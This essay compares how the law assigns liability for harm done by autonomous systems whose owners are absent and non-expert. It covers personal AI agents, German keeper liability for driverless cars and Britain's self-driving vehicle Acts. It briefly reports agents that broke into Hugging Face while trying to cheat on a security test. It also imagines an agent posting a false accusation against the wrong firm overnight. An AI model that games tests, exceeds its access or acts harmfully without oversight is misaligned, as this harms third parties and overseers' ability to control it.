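# Who answers for harm when autonomous systems belong to absent, non-expert owners

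## The problem and the legal tools for it

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person through that person's own accounts. It reads and sends email, fills in forms, and makes bookings and purchases, often without asking for approval of each step. Like driverless cars and some drones, it can harm people while its owner is busy elsewhere. Accident law mostly developed around people who were present when something went wrong and who knew, or should have known, how to stop it. Owners of autonomous systems are often absent and can't be expected to know how to stop the harm. Lawmakers have been writing rules for such cars and drones for roughly a decade, but have only started on agents.

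Suppose a woman wants a deposit back from a builder. She gives her agent access to her email and her account on a reviews site, tells it not to wake her with questions, and goes to bed. Overnight the agent confuses the builder with another firm that has nearly the same name. It posts that this second firm takes deposits and disappears, and sends the same warning to people who had asked on the site about hiring the firm. By morning the firm has lost two jobs. The agent's owner saw none of this happen. The agent kept a log of several hundred lines of searches, tool calls and error messages, but she could not have found the mistake in it even if she had stayed up all night to read it.

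### Absence and lack of expertise

The woman is an absent owner, meaning she owns or runs an autonomous system and is not watching it when it acts. She is also not an expert. The two conditions usually occur together, but they raise different legal problems.

An owner's absence undermines the assumption that somebody was in control at the moment of harm and that a court can examine that person's behaviour. When a self-driving Uber prototype killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide because she had been looking down just before the impact. Uber itself seems to have faced very few consequences, according to *Research Spotlight* (Puro, 2026), a profile of Gregory Keating, who studies tort law, the law of civil wrongs. If the car had carried no safety driver, prosecutors would have had no such lapse to prosecute.

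An owner's lack of expertise undermines a different assumption, that watching the system would have helped. Courts do not normally excuse people for lacking skill. English law holds a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, which is harsh but workable because most adults can learn to drive and the state tests whether they have. Reading an agent's logs is not a comparably common or tested skill, so a court would have little basis for deciding what a competent ordinary owner would have noticed.

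Experts can be absent too. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts how an agent working for Sebastian Heyneman agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. Heyneman is a startup founder, according to Hoodline's report on an unrelated episode, *SF Tech Founder's 'Bomb' Gadget Turns Davos Hotel Lobby Into Lockdown Zone* (2026), so the problem was probably not technical ignorance. An alarm or a request for approval might have been enough for him. Neither would have been enough for the woman with the builder, who would have approved posting the warning because she believed the agent had the right firm. An owner like her needs someone else to supervise the agent, and the law then has to specify who.

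### What accountability has to do

The wronged firm wants to know who is behind the posts, to be compensated for the lost jobs, and to have some assurance that the agent will not do this again. It also wants a person to explain what happened, take the posts down and tell the customers they were false. Accountability therefore involves four tasks: finding the responsible person, compensating the victim, preventing repetition, and making someone explain and correct what happened.

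A rule can do well at one of these and fail at the rest. Compulsory insurance may pay the firm within weeks but leave the software unchanged. A register of owners may identify an owner who is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too hard to reach for the firm to collect a court award. A software company may fix the fault without paying anyone or admitting that it existed.

Preventing mistakes matters more with autonomous systems than with people. In Puro's profile, Keating contrasts a driver's lapse with a software flaw, which produces the same failure whenever the same conditions return. A driver who has caused one crash may well be more careful afterwards, but an agent that confuses two similar company names will keep confusing them, possibly for every other owner of the product, until somebody fixes it. The owner who pays the damages usually cannot fix it.

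An agent's actions are hard to explain, even with good records. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) reports an example from Jordi Weinstock, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. A person gives a task to an agent, which splits it among thousands of subagents, and nobody can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Yao is more hopeful, and argues that the main evidence should be the full timestamped record of instructions, outputs, tool calls and approvals. Yao adds that where the record is missing, a court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging. That would help the building firm a good deal, but only if a company with lawyers and backups controls the logs, rather than the woman herself.

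### Four kinds of liability

Suppose a bakery's delivery van, parked on a hill, rolls away and knocks down a neighbour's garden wall. The neighbour has up to four ways to make someone else pay.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The neighbour would have to show that the driver took less care than a careful driver would, say by leaving the handbrake off, and that this brought the wall down. If the driver took reasonable care and the van rolled anyway, the claim fails and the neighbour pays for the wall. That outcome could be common with AI agents. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne suggests that negligence may be the wrong framework for agents if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that they harm third parties.

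Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. A neighbour harmed by a bakery's van, for example, need only show that the van caused the harm. Germany applies such a rule to a vehicle's keeper, the person who has it at their disposal and bears its costs. The usual justification is that whoever creates a risk for their own benefit should pay for the harm that results. The rule also spares the victim a dispute over technical details such as the state of the brakes. One drawback is that careful owners pay as much as careless ones. An owner who cannot influence how the machine behaves can respond only by buying a safer one, using it less or taking out insurance. Strict liability for owners may therefore compensate victims quite well but prevent further harm only indirectly, through what people are willing to buy.

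Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else. If the driver left the handbrake off during the morning round, the bakery is liable as the employer. If the driver had taken the van to the beach for the day without permission, it probably would not be liable. The doctrine is attractive for AI because an agent resembles an employee who works with little supervision. But vicarious liability ordinarily needs a wrongdoer whose fault can pass to the employer, and software is not a person in law. Before the doctrine could apply to AI agents, someone would have to decide what counts as wrongdoing by a program.

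Product liability makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defective product. If the handbrake cable snapped because of a manufacturing fault, the van's maker pays, even if no one at the factory was careless. Design faults are more difficult. Claimants in the United States generally have to show that a better and feasible design existed, and according to Puro, Keating expects this to become very complicated for AI systems that change quickly. Keating still suspects that courts will take roughly this approach to driverless cars, judging the car as if it were a human driver and adding a product liability analysis.

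The neighbour may be able to use several of these routes at once, against the driver, the bakery and the manufacturer. The neighbour's loss is also simpler than the building firm's, because courts readily award damages for property damage and physical injury. In negligence, they are much more reluctant to compensate lost income on its own, and lost income is a large part of the harm that a program with access to email and a credit card can do. Damage to reputation falls under defamation, which has its own rules about fault.

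### Straying animals

The law has dealt for centuries with property that moves on its own. Keating's example in Puro's profile is a cow that wanders onto a neighbour's land and eats the grass, which makes its owner liable for trespass. Under the old English rule, livestock owners were liable even if they had been careful. Owners of dogs and other tame animals were strictly liable for an attack only if it was proved that they already knew the animal was dangerous. Making the owner of cattle liable was a choice about who should build the fence, and ranching states in the American West long put that burden on farmers, who had to fence cattle out.

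Farrar describes a scheme for AI that Weinstock and two colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, based on medieval English animal law. It sorts systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can be held to account for them. The scheme calls a low-risk system with a clear owner, such as a city government's advice chatbot, a Pomeranian. A high-risk system with an accountable owner, such as software that controls a vehicle, is a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An open-source model that thousands of developers copy and modify is a fox, which people largely tolerate although nobody in particular answers for it. Wolves, which medieval England hunted down, are dangerous systems without meaningful human oversight or an identifiable person responsible.

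The scheme is useful because it treats ownership as a fact to establish for each system. The woman's agent has an owner, so it is some sort of dog, but if the building firm cannot find out who owns it, the firm is no better off than if it were a wolf. Losing control of an agent is also different from losing track of its owner. Farrar's nearest real example of a wolf is the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face. It was soon clear whose agents they were. Chesterman (2026) similarly argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control.

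The comparison is weak in one respect, because a cow has no designer or manufacturer to blame. Its owner also knows roughly what cows do and can put up a fence. An agent's behaviour comes largely from the companies that trained the model and built the software around it, and its owner may not know what it can do. Keating accepts that an autonomous machine's acts could be imputed to someone automatically, as the cow's are, and leaves open whether that should be the owner, the manufacturer or the software developer.

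### Personal agents in use

Until recently these questions concerned a small number of enthusiasts. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026, free for most uses. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises a product with "no technical experience required" that keeps working after people close the app. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Regular use is lower. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal figures reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

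OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which it sells as part of ChatGPT, at first only on its more expensive plans. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and extended them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts its owner connects, and it can now sign in to websites with the owner's stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI advertises Dots for use at home as well as at work. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples, including a Dot that notices a rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal, and one that rearranges the shifts at a volunteer event.

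Both companies have built in checks. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and Meta says that a separate program on the same machine must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that when a Dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it has read-only access to the owner's apps, and actions that could affect accounts or share information must pass an automatic review. OpenAI also tells users to review consequential work because the agents "can still make mistakes." These measures deal fairly well with the owner's absence, since they bring the owner back for the most important decisions. They do less about lack of expertise, because an owner who cannot recognize a bad plan can still approve it.

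OpenClaw, by contrast, is open-source software that people install themselves, on their own hardware or on a rented cloud machine. It connects to chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack and can use files, commands and a browser, as Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* explains. It wakes on a schedule and keeps its memory between sessions. Installing it used to require some technical confidence, but version 2.0, released around the start of September 2026, simplified the setup, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Presumably more of its owners will now be unable to repair it.

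### Hosted and self-hosted agents

Muse and Dots are hosted agents, which means they run on a company's servers. Each Muse has its own virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside Meta's cloud. Each Dot has a cloud computer at OpenAI, but can also work on the owner's laptop with permission. The provider, the company that supplies the agent to the individual, therefore knows which account an agent belongs to and can switch it off. Riley reports that OpenAI's monitoring system can pause or stop a Dot over a safety concern. If the building firm could show that a Dot wrote the posts, OpenAI could in principle work out whose Dot it was, though it might well want a court order before telling anyone.

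Providers may become less able to see what agents do. Meta has announced a version of Muse that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta cannot read its contents. Meta would presumably still know who the account holder is and be able to shut the machine down, but it could no longer say what the agent had done or why. A stranger harmed by the agent would depend on the owner to open the records.

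When a self-hosted agent runs on the individual's own or rented computer, the owner may be the only person able to do any of this. OpenClaw's documentation is written for a single trusted operator per installation, and it leaves that operator to contain the damage and collect the evidence after a suspected break-in. This is sensible for a professional, but in the case of the woman with the builder, the only person who can stop the agent or preserve its logs does not know how, and might have reason to delete the logs if she did.

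How hard a self-hosted agent is to trace or stop depends on where its model runs. Many OpenClaw users send their instructions to a company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude. That company does not control the agent's software, but it can trace and cut off the customer's account. Other owners also run the model at home, where no model company can withdraw it. *OpenClaw Security Hardening* (2026), a guide for home users, recommends running a downloadable Qwen model on the owner's machine and using a cloud service only as a fallback.

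The victim may still have a lead if the agent acted through an account in its owner's name, as the woman's did. If the agent had opened its own account under an invented name, the victim might be unable to trace it any further. Proposals for an agent ID, a verifiable identifier that links an agent to a responsible person or company, are meant to close this gap. In the meantime, the reviews site can delete the posts and close the account, but an agent still running on someone's home computer can open another.

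## Germany: the keeper pays and must supply a trained supervisor

A driverless car is much easier to trace than an AI agent on a home computer because its number plate leads to a registered keeper. German law has long made the keeper pay for accidents without proof of fault. When parliament allowed driverless cars on the roads in 2021, it kept this rule and required the keeper to provide a trained person who can stop the car remotely. The keeper can therefore be absent and know nothing about software, as long as a trained supervisor is available.

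### What the victim has to show

The liability rule is in section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, or StVG; Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). *Anspruch auf Schadensersatz gegen den KFZ-Halter aus Gefährdungshaftung* (Bezzenberger, 2007) sets out, for law students, the steps of such a claim. If a driverless delivery van misjudges a junction and hits a cyclist, breaking her leg and wrecking her bicycle, she has to show that she was injured or her property was damaged. She also has to show that the harm happened in the operation of the van and arose from the dangers of a vehicle in operation, and that the defendant is the keeper. She does not have to find the error in the software. A court will reduce her damages if she was partly to blame.

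The keeper does not have to be the owner, as a 2026 bill before the German Bundestag makes clear. A bakery that leases a van from a bank and runs it at its own expense is the van's keeper. A passenger who orders a robotaxi ride does not become the vehicle's keeper.

Section 7 covers only death, injury and property damage. A company that loses a contract because the van broke down and blocked the road has no claim under this section. A similar rule would not help the building firm in the earlier example either.

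### Exceptions and caps

The keeper does not have to pay if force majeure caused the accident. Bezzenberger's outline defines this as an event that comes entirely from outside the operation of the vehicle and that human insight and experience could neither foresee nor prevent, which might include a sudden landslide. Software errors normally don't qualify, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, because faults in a vehicle's automation are part of its own operating risk. The keeper therefore normally remains liable even if nobody could have predicted the error.

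Someone who takes the car without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place. The keeper remains liable as well if their own fault made this possible, for instance because they left the key in an unlocked car. This exception does not protect a keeper who lent the car to the user or employed them to drive it. It is less clear how the exception would apply to a hacker who takes control of a car remotely. If it did apply, the victim could claim against the hacker, whom she would probably never find, and against the keeper only if the keeper had been careless, perhaps by ignoring a security update.

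Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act also does not apply to vehicles that can't go faster than 20 kilometres an hour, unless they are autonomous vehicles driving themselves. Without this exception, victims of the slowest driverless shuttles would have to prove fault.

The Act caps what the keeper owes under section 7. For an ordinary car, the limit is €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property damage. For automated and autonomous driving, the limits are €10 million and €2 million. If a driverless van injured four people with losses of €5 million each, each would receive €2.5 million. Negligence claims under the Civil Code have no cap, so a victim with very large losses has a reason to look for somebody who was careless. Such a person is harder to find when the car has no driver, so the higher limits matter more.

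### The insurer

Every car in Germany must have liability insurance, and section 115 of the Insurance Contract Act lets the victim claim directly from the insurer. The victim does not need to know whether the keeper has any money or is willing to cooperate. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the direct claim gets victims paid quickly, even when the case raises technical questions or a dispute about fault could take a long time. The German insurer pays because the insured person is liable, whereas Britain has made the insurer itself liable first for self-driving cars.

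The 2021 law left this arrangement in place and extended the compulsory insurance to cover the technical supervisor. An injured person can also sue the supervisor, but must prove a culpable breach of duty, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver is at fault until the driver disproves it. The cyclist would therefore have a harder case against the supervisor than against a driver, but she would seldom need to sue the supervisor because she could claim from the keeper's insurer.

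### What the 2021 law added

German law distinguishes two kinds of self-driving car. An automated car, which engineers call Level 3, has a person in the driver's seat who may look away from the road but must take over promptly when the system signals. That person is still legally the driver. An autonomous car, or Level 4, needs no driver but may drive itself only within an area that the authorities have approved. The 2021 law covers autonomous cars, and its main innovation is the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, a named person who can switch off the autonomous driving or approve a manoeuvre.

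The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it must stop in as safe a place as possible and turn on its hazard lights. For example, if it comes up behind a broken-down lorry and could pass only by crossing a solid line, it stops, proposes a way round, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge whether that is safe. The supervisor then approves the manoeuvre or leaves the car where it is. The car must also refuse any manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor that would endanger people.

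The implementing regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV; Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), requires the supervisor to contact any passengers immediately after a safety stop and find out why the car stopped before letting it continue. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must drive the car manually until the defect is repaired.

The regulation requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. Supervisors must also complete the manufacturer's training for the car, hold a driving licence of the right class, and have no more than three penalty points. They may use assistants who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor industry. These assistants must retrain with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes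 simulated breakdowns.

The keeper must store thirteen kinds of data, including the car's position, speed, software version and any commands it received from outside. The duty applies to accidents and near misses, interventions by the supervisor, unplanned swerves and operating faults. Under the Road Traffic Act, an injured person can demand from the keeper whatever data they need for their claim. The data can help explain what happened, but only if the keeper has kept it, and an ordinary victim would still need an expert to read it.

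Manufacturers have the duties that keepers could not perform. They must assess the car's risks, prove that its electronics are secure against attack for as long as it is in use, and give a binding declaration that it meets the technical requirements. They must also offer training and report any tampering they discover. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, grants the operating permit and can require access to the software and algorithms.

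### What a private owner would have to do

A retired teacher in Kassel who wants an autonomous car to take her to her sister's village would first need a model that already has an operating permit. As the keeper, she would have to map the roads she wants to use and apply to the responsible authority for approval. The authority can make her pay for expert reports on whether the roads are suitable. If she later wanted to visit the coast, the car could not drive itself beyond the approved area. If she sold the car, the buyer would also need an approved area.

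The running duties are more demanding, as the following table shows.

| Duty | When | Could she do it herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Test drive, then a check of brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and safety systems | Every day before the car starts work | Not without a trade or engineering qualification and the manufacturer's training |
| Full inspection following the manufacturer's manual | Every 90 days | Not without the same qualifications |
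| Main inspection for roadworthiness | Every six months | No, she would take it to an official inspector |
| Technical supervision, with suitable rooms and computer systems | Whenever the car drives itself | Only if she qualified as a supervisor |
| Data storage and written inspection reports | Throughout | Partly, with the manufacturer's equipment and her mechanic's help |
| Liability insurance | Before registration and throughout | Yes |

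If the daily test drive and check took half an hour, a car used every day would need about 180 hours of a qualified person's time a year. The owner would also need a supervisor on call for every journey. One supervisor could presumably look after several cars, since the law does not require constant watching, but an owner with only one car has no others to spread the cost across.

She could hire a company to do nearly all of this, but she would still be the keeper and would have to ensure that the company did the work. If she neglected her duties and someone was hurt, she might face an uncapped negligence claim. It would be simpler for the company to be the keeper and sell her rides. Companies also find the requirements burdensome. A 2024 Fraunhofer study, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste summarise, reported complaints that the qualifications required of supervisors and maintenance staff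 were too high.

The rules were probably not meant for people like her. A 2022 study by the research group innocam.NRW, also cited by the parliamentary researchers, identified passenger and freight services in defined areas as the main use for Level 4, ahead of private cars. German law in effect solves the problem of the non-expert owner by requiring so much expertise that private ownership makes little sense.

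### Vehicles approved so far

In its bill for the 2021 law, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the Bundesregierung set out to move autonomous vehicles from testing into regular operation. But on April 27, 2026, the KBA told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. The KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and the permit holders were mainly large manufacturers and start-ups.

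Later reports also describe trials. Popa's *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (2026) reports that Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia was offering free rides in Hamburg in July with safety operators on board. Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet* reports that Moia and the transit company Hochbahn are continuing a trial there beyond its planned end. In November another automated shuttle received a permit for public roads, again a test permit, according to idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026). Volkswagen plans to start series production of its self-driving van in 2027, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026).

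In April, nobody had a Level 4 car with a regular permit. A private person could in theory apply for a test permit, but the applicant must have enough technical knowledge to develop and test the system. The technical supervisor must also be on site during tests of autonomous driving. Germany has therefore hardly tried out in practice the arrangement that the 2021 law was written for, with an absent keeper and a remote supervisor.

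Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold private buyers approved Level 3 systems for about €6,000 extra, but both announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because the systems cost too much and too few customers wanted them. Cars with these systems still had a driver who could take over.

### Should the keeper pay for faults in the software?

The case for keeper liability is strong from the victim's point of view. The keeper benefits from the car and is easy to find through the number plate, and the insurer has the money to pay. A victim who had to sue the manufacturer instead would need to prove a defect in a system she has never seen, perhaps made by a company on another continent. Germany imposes strict liability for drones too.

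But even the most careful keeper cannot influence the software. The objection applies to the accidents most characteristic of autonomous driving, though not to every accident, because keepers do control maintenance, the area of operation and the choice of supervisor.

The usual answer is recourse, in which the keeper's insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may also be liable to the victim for a defective product or negligence, and an insurer that has paid can pursue that claim. In principle, the cyclist gets her money quickly, and the insurer and the manufacturer, which both have lawyers and engineers, argue about the software afterwards.

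The Wissenschaftliche Dienste, drawing on a 2025 law-journal article by Wern and Lenzen, report that recourse is often slow and often fails because the insurer cannot prove a specific breach of duty. The systems are complex, the insurer has limited access to their data, and data protection law leaves some doubt about what it may see. No Level 4 cars are in regular operation, so this experience must come mostly from cars with drivers. Recourse may be harder for autonomous cars, because software makes more of the decisions, or easier, because they have to record more data.

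The EU's new Product Liability Directive should help because it expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to show. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so insurers will have to pursue claims over older cars under the old rules for years.

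When recourse fails, the cost stays with the insurer and reaches keepers through their premiums. This spares any single keeper from ruin, which answers much of the complaint about fairness, but it puts little direct pressure on the manufacturer to fix the fault. Insurers could charge more for a model that crashes often, and buyers might then avoid it, but only after enough accidents to reveal a pattern.

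To prevent harm, German law relies more on the KBA than on the threat of damages. The KBA must withdraw a model's operating permit if it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb, and it can suspend the permit while it investigates. A legal challenge does not delay a withdrawal. Manufacturers also need the KBA's approval before using any modification made after the permit was granted. This should stop some bad updates, but it could also delay good ones. The association of German transport companies has complained that even an update for passengers' comfort might trigger a new assessment of the whole system.

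Shenzhen's 2022 regulations on intelligent connected vehicles divide responsibility similarly. If a fully autonomous car causes harm while it has no driver, its owner or manager must compensate the victim, and can then claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the harm. The "manager" resembles the German keeper, since it can be the company that runs the car rather than the one that owns it. However, the Shenzhen rule applies only where responsibility for the accident falls on the car's side, so a victim may have to argue about who caused the collision before anyone pays. In Germany the keeper is liable from the start, and the dispute is mostly about whether the victim's own fault should reduce the compensation.

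## Britain: the insurer pays first and the user is not treated as the driver

A German insurer pays after an accident because the keeper is liable. British law does not make keepers strictly liable, so a person hit by an ordinary car normally has to show that its driver was careless. This rule would be of little help to someone hit by a car that nobody was driving. Parliament therefore made the insurer itself liable when a self-driving car causes an accident, and in 2024 it decided that a company or other body must answer for how each self-driving car drives. Most of the 2024 rules are not yet in force.

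### What the insurer owes

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers accidents that a car causes while driving itself on a road or in another public place. According to a chapter on the Act by James Goudkamp, its liability rules have applied in England, Wales and Scotland since April 21, 2021, but do not apply in Northern Ireland.

Suppose a plumber in Leeds lets his car drive him home, and it knocks a cyclist off her bicycle. She can claim from his insurer if she shows that the car was driving itself and caused the accident. She does not have to show that the plumber, the manufacturer or anyone else did something wrong. The car need only be a partial cause, although the Act does not explain what "caused" means when, for example, a car brakes correctly and somebody runs into the back of it.

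The insurer must pay for death, injury and property damage. The Act caps the amount for property but not for injuries. If the cyclist was partly to blame, she receives less. Courts normally work out such reductions by comparing the victim's fault with the defendant's. The insurer has no conduct of its own to compare, so the Act treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault.

The plumber can claim for his own injuries too. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that compulsory motor insurance normally covers only a driver's liability to others, but a person who has handed the driving to the car is in much the same position as a passenger. He loses this claim if the accident was entirely due to his negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate.

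This arrangement depends on the car being insured. If a public body is exempt from compulsory insurance and has none, the 2018 Act makes the body liable as the car's owner. If a private owner has failed to insure the car, the Act makes neither an insurer nor the owner automatically liable. For ordinary cars, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which the insurance industry funds, compensates victims of uninsured drivers. The Department for Transport says it is working with the Bureau to give victims of uninsured self-driving cars a way to claim compensation too.

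Once the insurer and the cyclist have settled the amount, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to her, such as another driver who cut in front of the car or a manufacturer whose software was defective. But the insurer gets only the claim the cyclist would have had, so recovering the money from a manufacturer may be as difficult as in Germany.

### Altered software and missed updates

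The plumber was not driving, so normally the insurer can't recover the money from him. The 2018 Act makes an exception for two things an owner does control: altering the car's software in a way the policy prohibits, and failing to install a safety-critical update, which the Act defines as one without which the car would be unsafe to use.

If either of these directly causes an accident, the policy may exclude or limit the plumber's claim for his own injuries. The insurer must still pay the cyclist in full, because it cannot use the exclusion against her. It can then recover that money from the plumber, to the extent the policy allows. If her injury is serious, the amount could be more than he owns. Someone who borrows a car with altered software has more protection, since the insurer must show that the borrower knew the policy prohibited the alteration.

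A non-expert can easily comply with the rule on alterations, since he is unlikely to rewrite a car's software. The rule on updates is harder to judge. It applies if the plumber knew, or "ought reasonably to know", that the update was safety-critical. He would have a poor excuse for ignoring a message telling him not to use self-driving until he had installed the update, but a much better one if the message mentioned only "general improvements" and arrived with six others. The Act does not specify how clear a warning must be, so the first cases may depend on how manufacturers word their notifications.

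A better solution would be for the car to block self-driving until it has the update. The Department for Transport says that approval conditions may cover a car's ability to recognise and enforce its own safe operating limits. If regulators required such a block, owners would not have to judge anything about the software, and the exclusion would matter mainly for people who tampered with the block.

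### The company that answers for the driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a car, or a type of car, if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The authorisation must state where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself. The safety principles that guide these decisions must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

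Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring the car continues to meet this test. The entity will presumably be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and it will be named in a public register. The Department for Transport says the entity should have enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and to pay any penalties.

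The entity answers mainly to the government. If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the 2024 Act allows the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. A suspension can cover every car of the same type. Regulators can also issue fines and orders to correct the fault. Separate inspectors will investigate accidents to find causes without assigning blame, as aircraft and train accident investigators do.

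The Act also makes it a crime for the entity to give the government false information about safety or to withhold information that it has a duty to provide. An individual who commits these offences faces up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. The company may have to name a person responsible for the information, who can also be guilty. In the Arizona case, prosecutors charged the safety driver. The British offences are aimed at people who knew more about the system than the person sitting in it, though they punish concealment rather than bad engineering.

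The cyclist claims from the insurer. The 2024 Act does not make the entity automatically liable to her, and the insurer can pursue the entity only if the entity was negligent or liable on some other ground. If the entity went out of business, the Secretary of State could withdraw the car's authorisation, and the plumber would then have to drive the car himself.

### The person in the driver's seat

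Some cars will need a person who can take over. The 2024 Act calls this person the "user-in-charge", somebody who is in the car and in a position to control it but is not doing so. Users-in-charge commit no offence through the way the car drives itself, even if it speeds or drives dangerously. This immunity continues for a moment after the car hands back control, so the user is not guilty of causing a collision if the car returned control too late for a careful and competent driver to avoid it.

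For most other purposes the law still treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The plumber must have a driving licence, be sober, stay awake in the driver's seat and report accidents to the police. According to the Department for Transport, he doesn't have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when he has to take over, but not his phone. He commits an offence if he starts the self-driving feature when it would be obvious to a careful user that the car's condition makes it dangerous, for instance because a tyre is shredded.

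When the plumber needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand", a warning that he must take control by the end of a set period. The 2024 Act does not fix the length of this period, but an existing United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds. If he has not responded when the period ends, he becomes responsible for the driving again, but the car must still deal safely with his failure to respond. If it does not, he keeps his immunity for any offence that results.

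The user-in-charge can also lose the immunity by deliberately interfering with the car so that it drives itself outside the places or conditions its authorisation covers. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if he gets out and leaves the car where it stopped. Avoiding liability under these exceptions takes ordinary responsibility but no technical knowledge. He may be inattentive but is never far away, so he is only partly an absent owner.

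### Sending an empty car on an errand

Suppose the plumber is repairing a customer's boiler and wants to send his empty car to the station to fetch his mother. Even if he watches the car's cameras on his phone, the 2024 Act allows the journey only if the car has a self-driving feature that the government has authorised for use with no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator oversees the journey.

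If he sent the car without a licensed operator, he could go to prison for up to two years. The maximum rises to five years if the car seriously injured someone and to life if it killed someone. He would have a defence if he did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that the journey lacked the required oversight. This defence might apply if the operator had lost its licence overnight without telling him.

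The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Department for Transport suggests that the operator might monitor the car's location and load, talk to passengers, send out a support vehicle or advise the car's software on how to get past an obstacle. The software should still make the final decision on how to drive. Operators might also do some limited remote driving, such as moving a car to the roadside after a breakdown. The same company may be both the self-driving entity and the operator.

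The plumber could still own the car. The Department for Transport expects that a private owner may remain responsible for insuring the car and keeping it roadworthy, while the operator handles tasks such as breakdowns. The plumber would probably subscribe to an operator's service, much as people now pay for breakdown cover. In principle he could apply for a licence himself, since the Act provides for licensing "persons", but he would have to show good repute, sound finances and the ability to handle problems while the car was moving. He could hardly handle those problems while repairing a boiler.

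Germany also requires a trained supervisor, but the keeper must provide one. In Britain the licensed operator has its own duties to the regulator, so a non-expert owner does not have to judge whether the supervision is good enough. The cost of this supervision is unknown. The Department for Transport has asked for evidence on how many cars one remote assistant should be allowed to support, what training assistants need and how long they may work. If the rules allow only a few cars for each assistant, an occasional trip to the station may cost more than a taxi.

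### What is in force

The plumber cannot do any of this yet, because the 2024 Act prevents the Secretary of State from authorising a car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The government consulted on ten draft principles until September 9, 2026, and expects the whole scheme to operate from the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

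The Department for Transport also gathered evidence between December 4, 2025 and March 5, 2026 on the detailed rules, including those for users-in-charge, operators and insurance. TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* reported that the department planned to consult again in the second half of 2026, once it had drafted the regulations.

Two smaller parts of the programme are further along. In a June 2025 statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister announced that the government would bring forward the rules for passenger services without drivers. The legal basis for permits took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. These permits are for businesses such as robotaxi companies, not for someone who wants to send out a private car.

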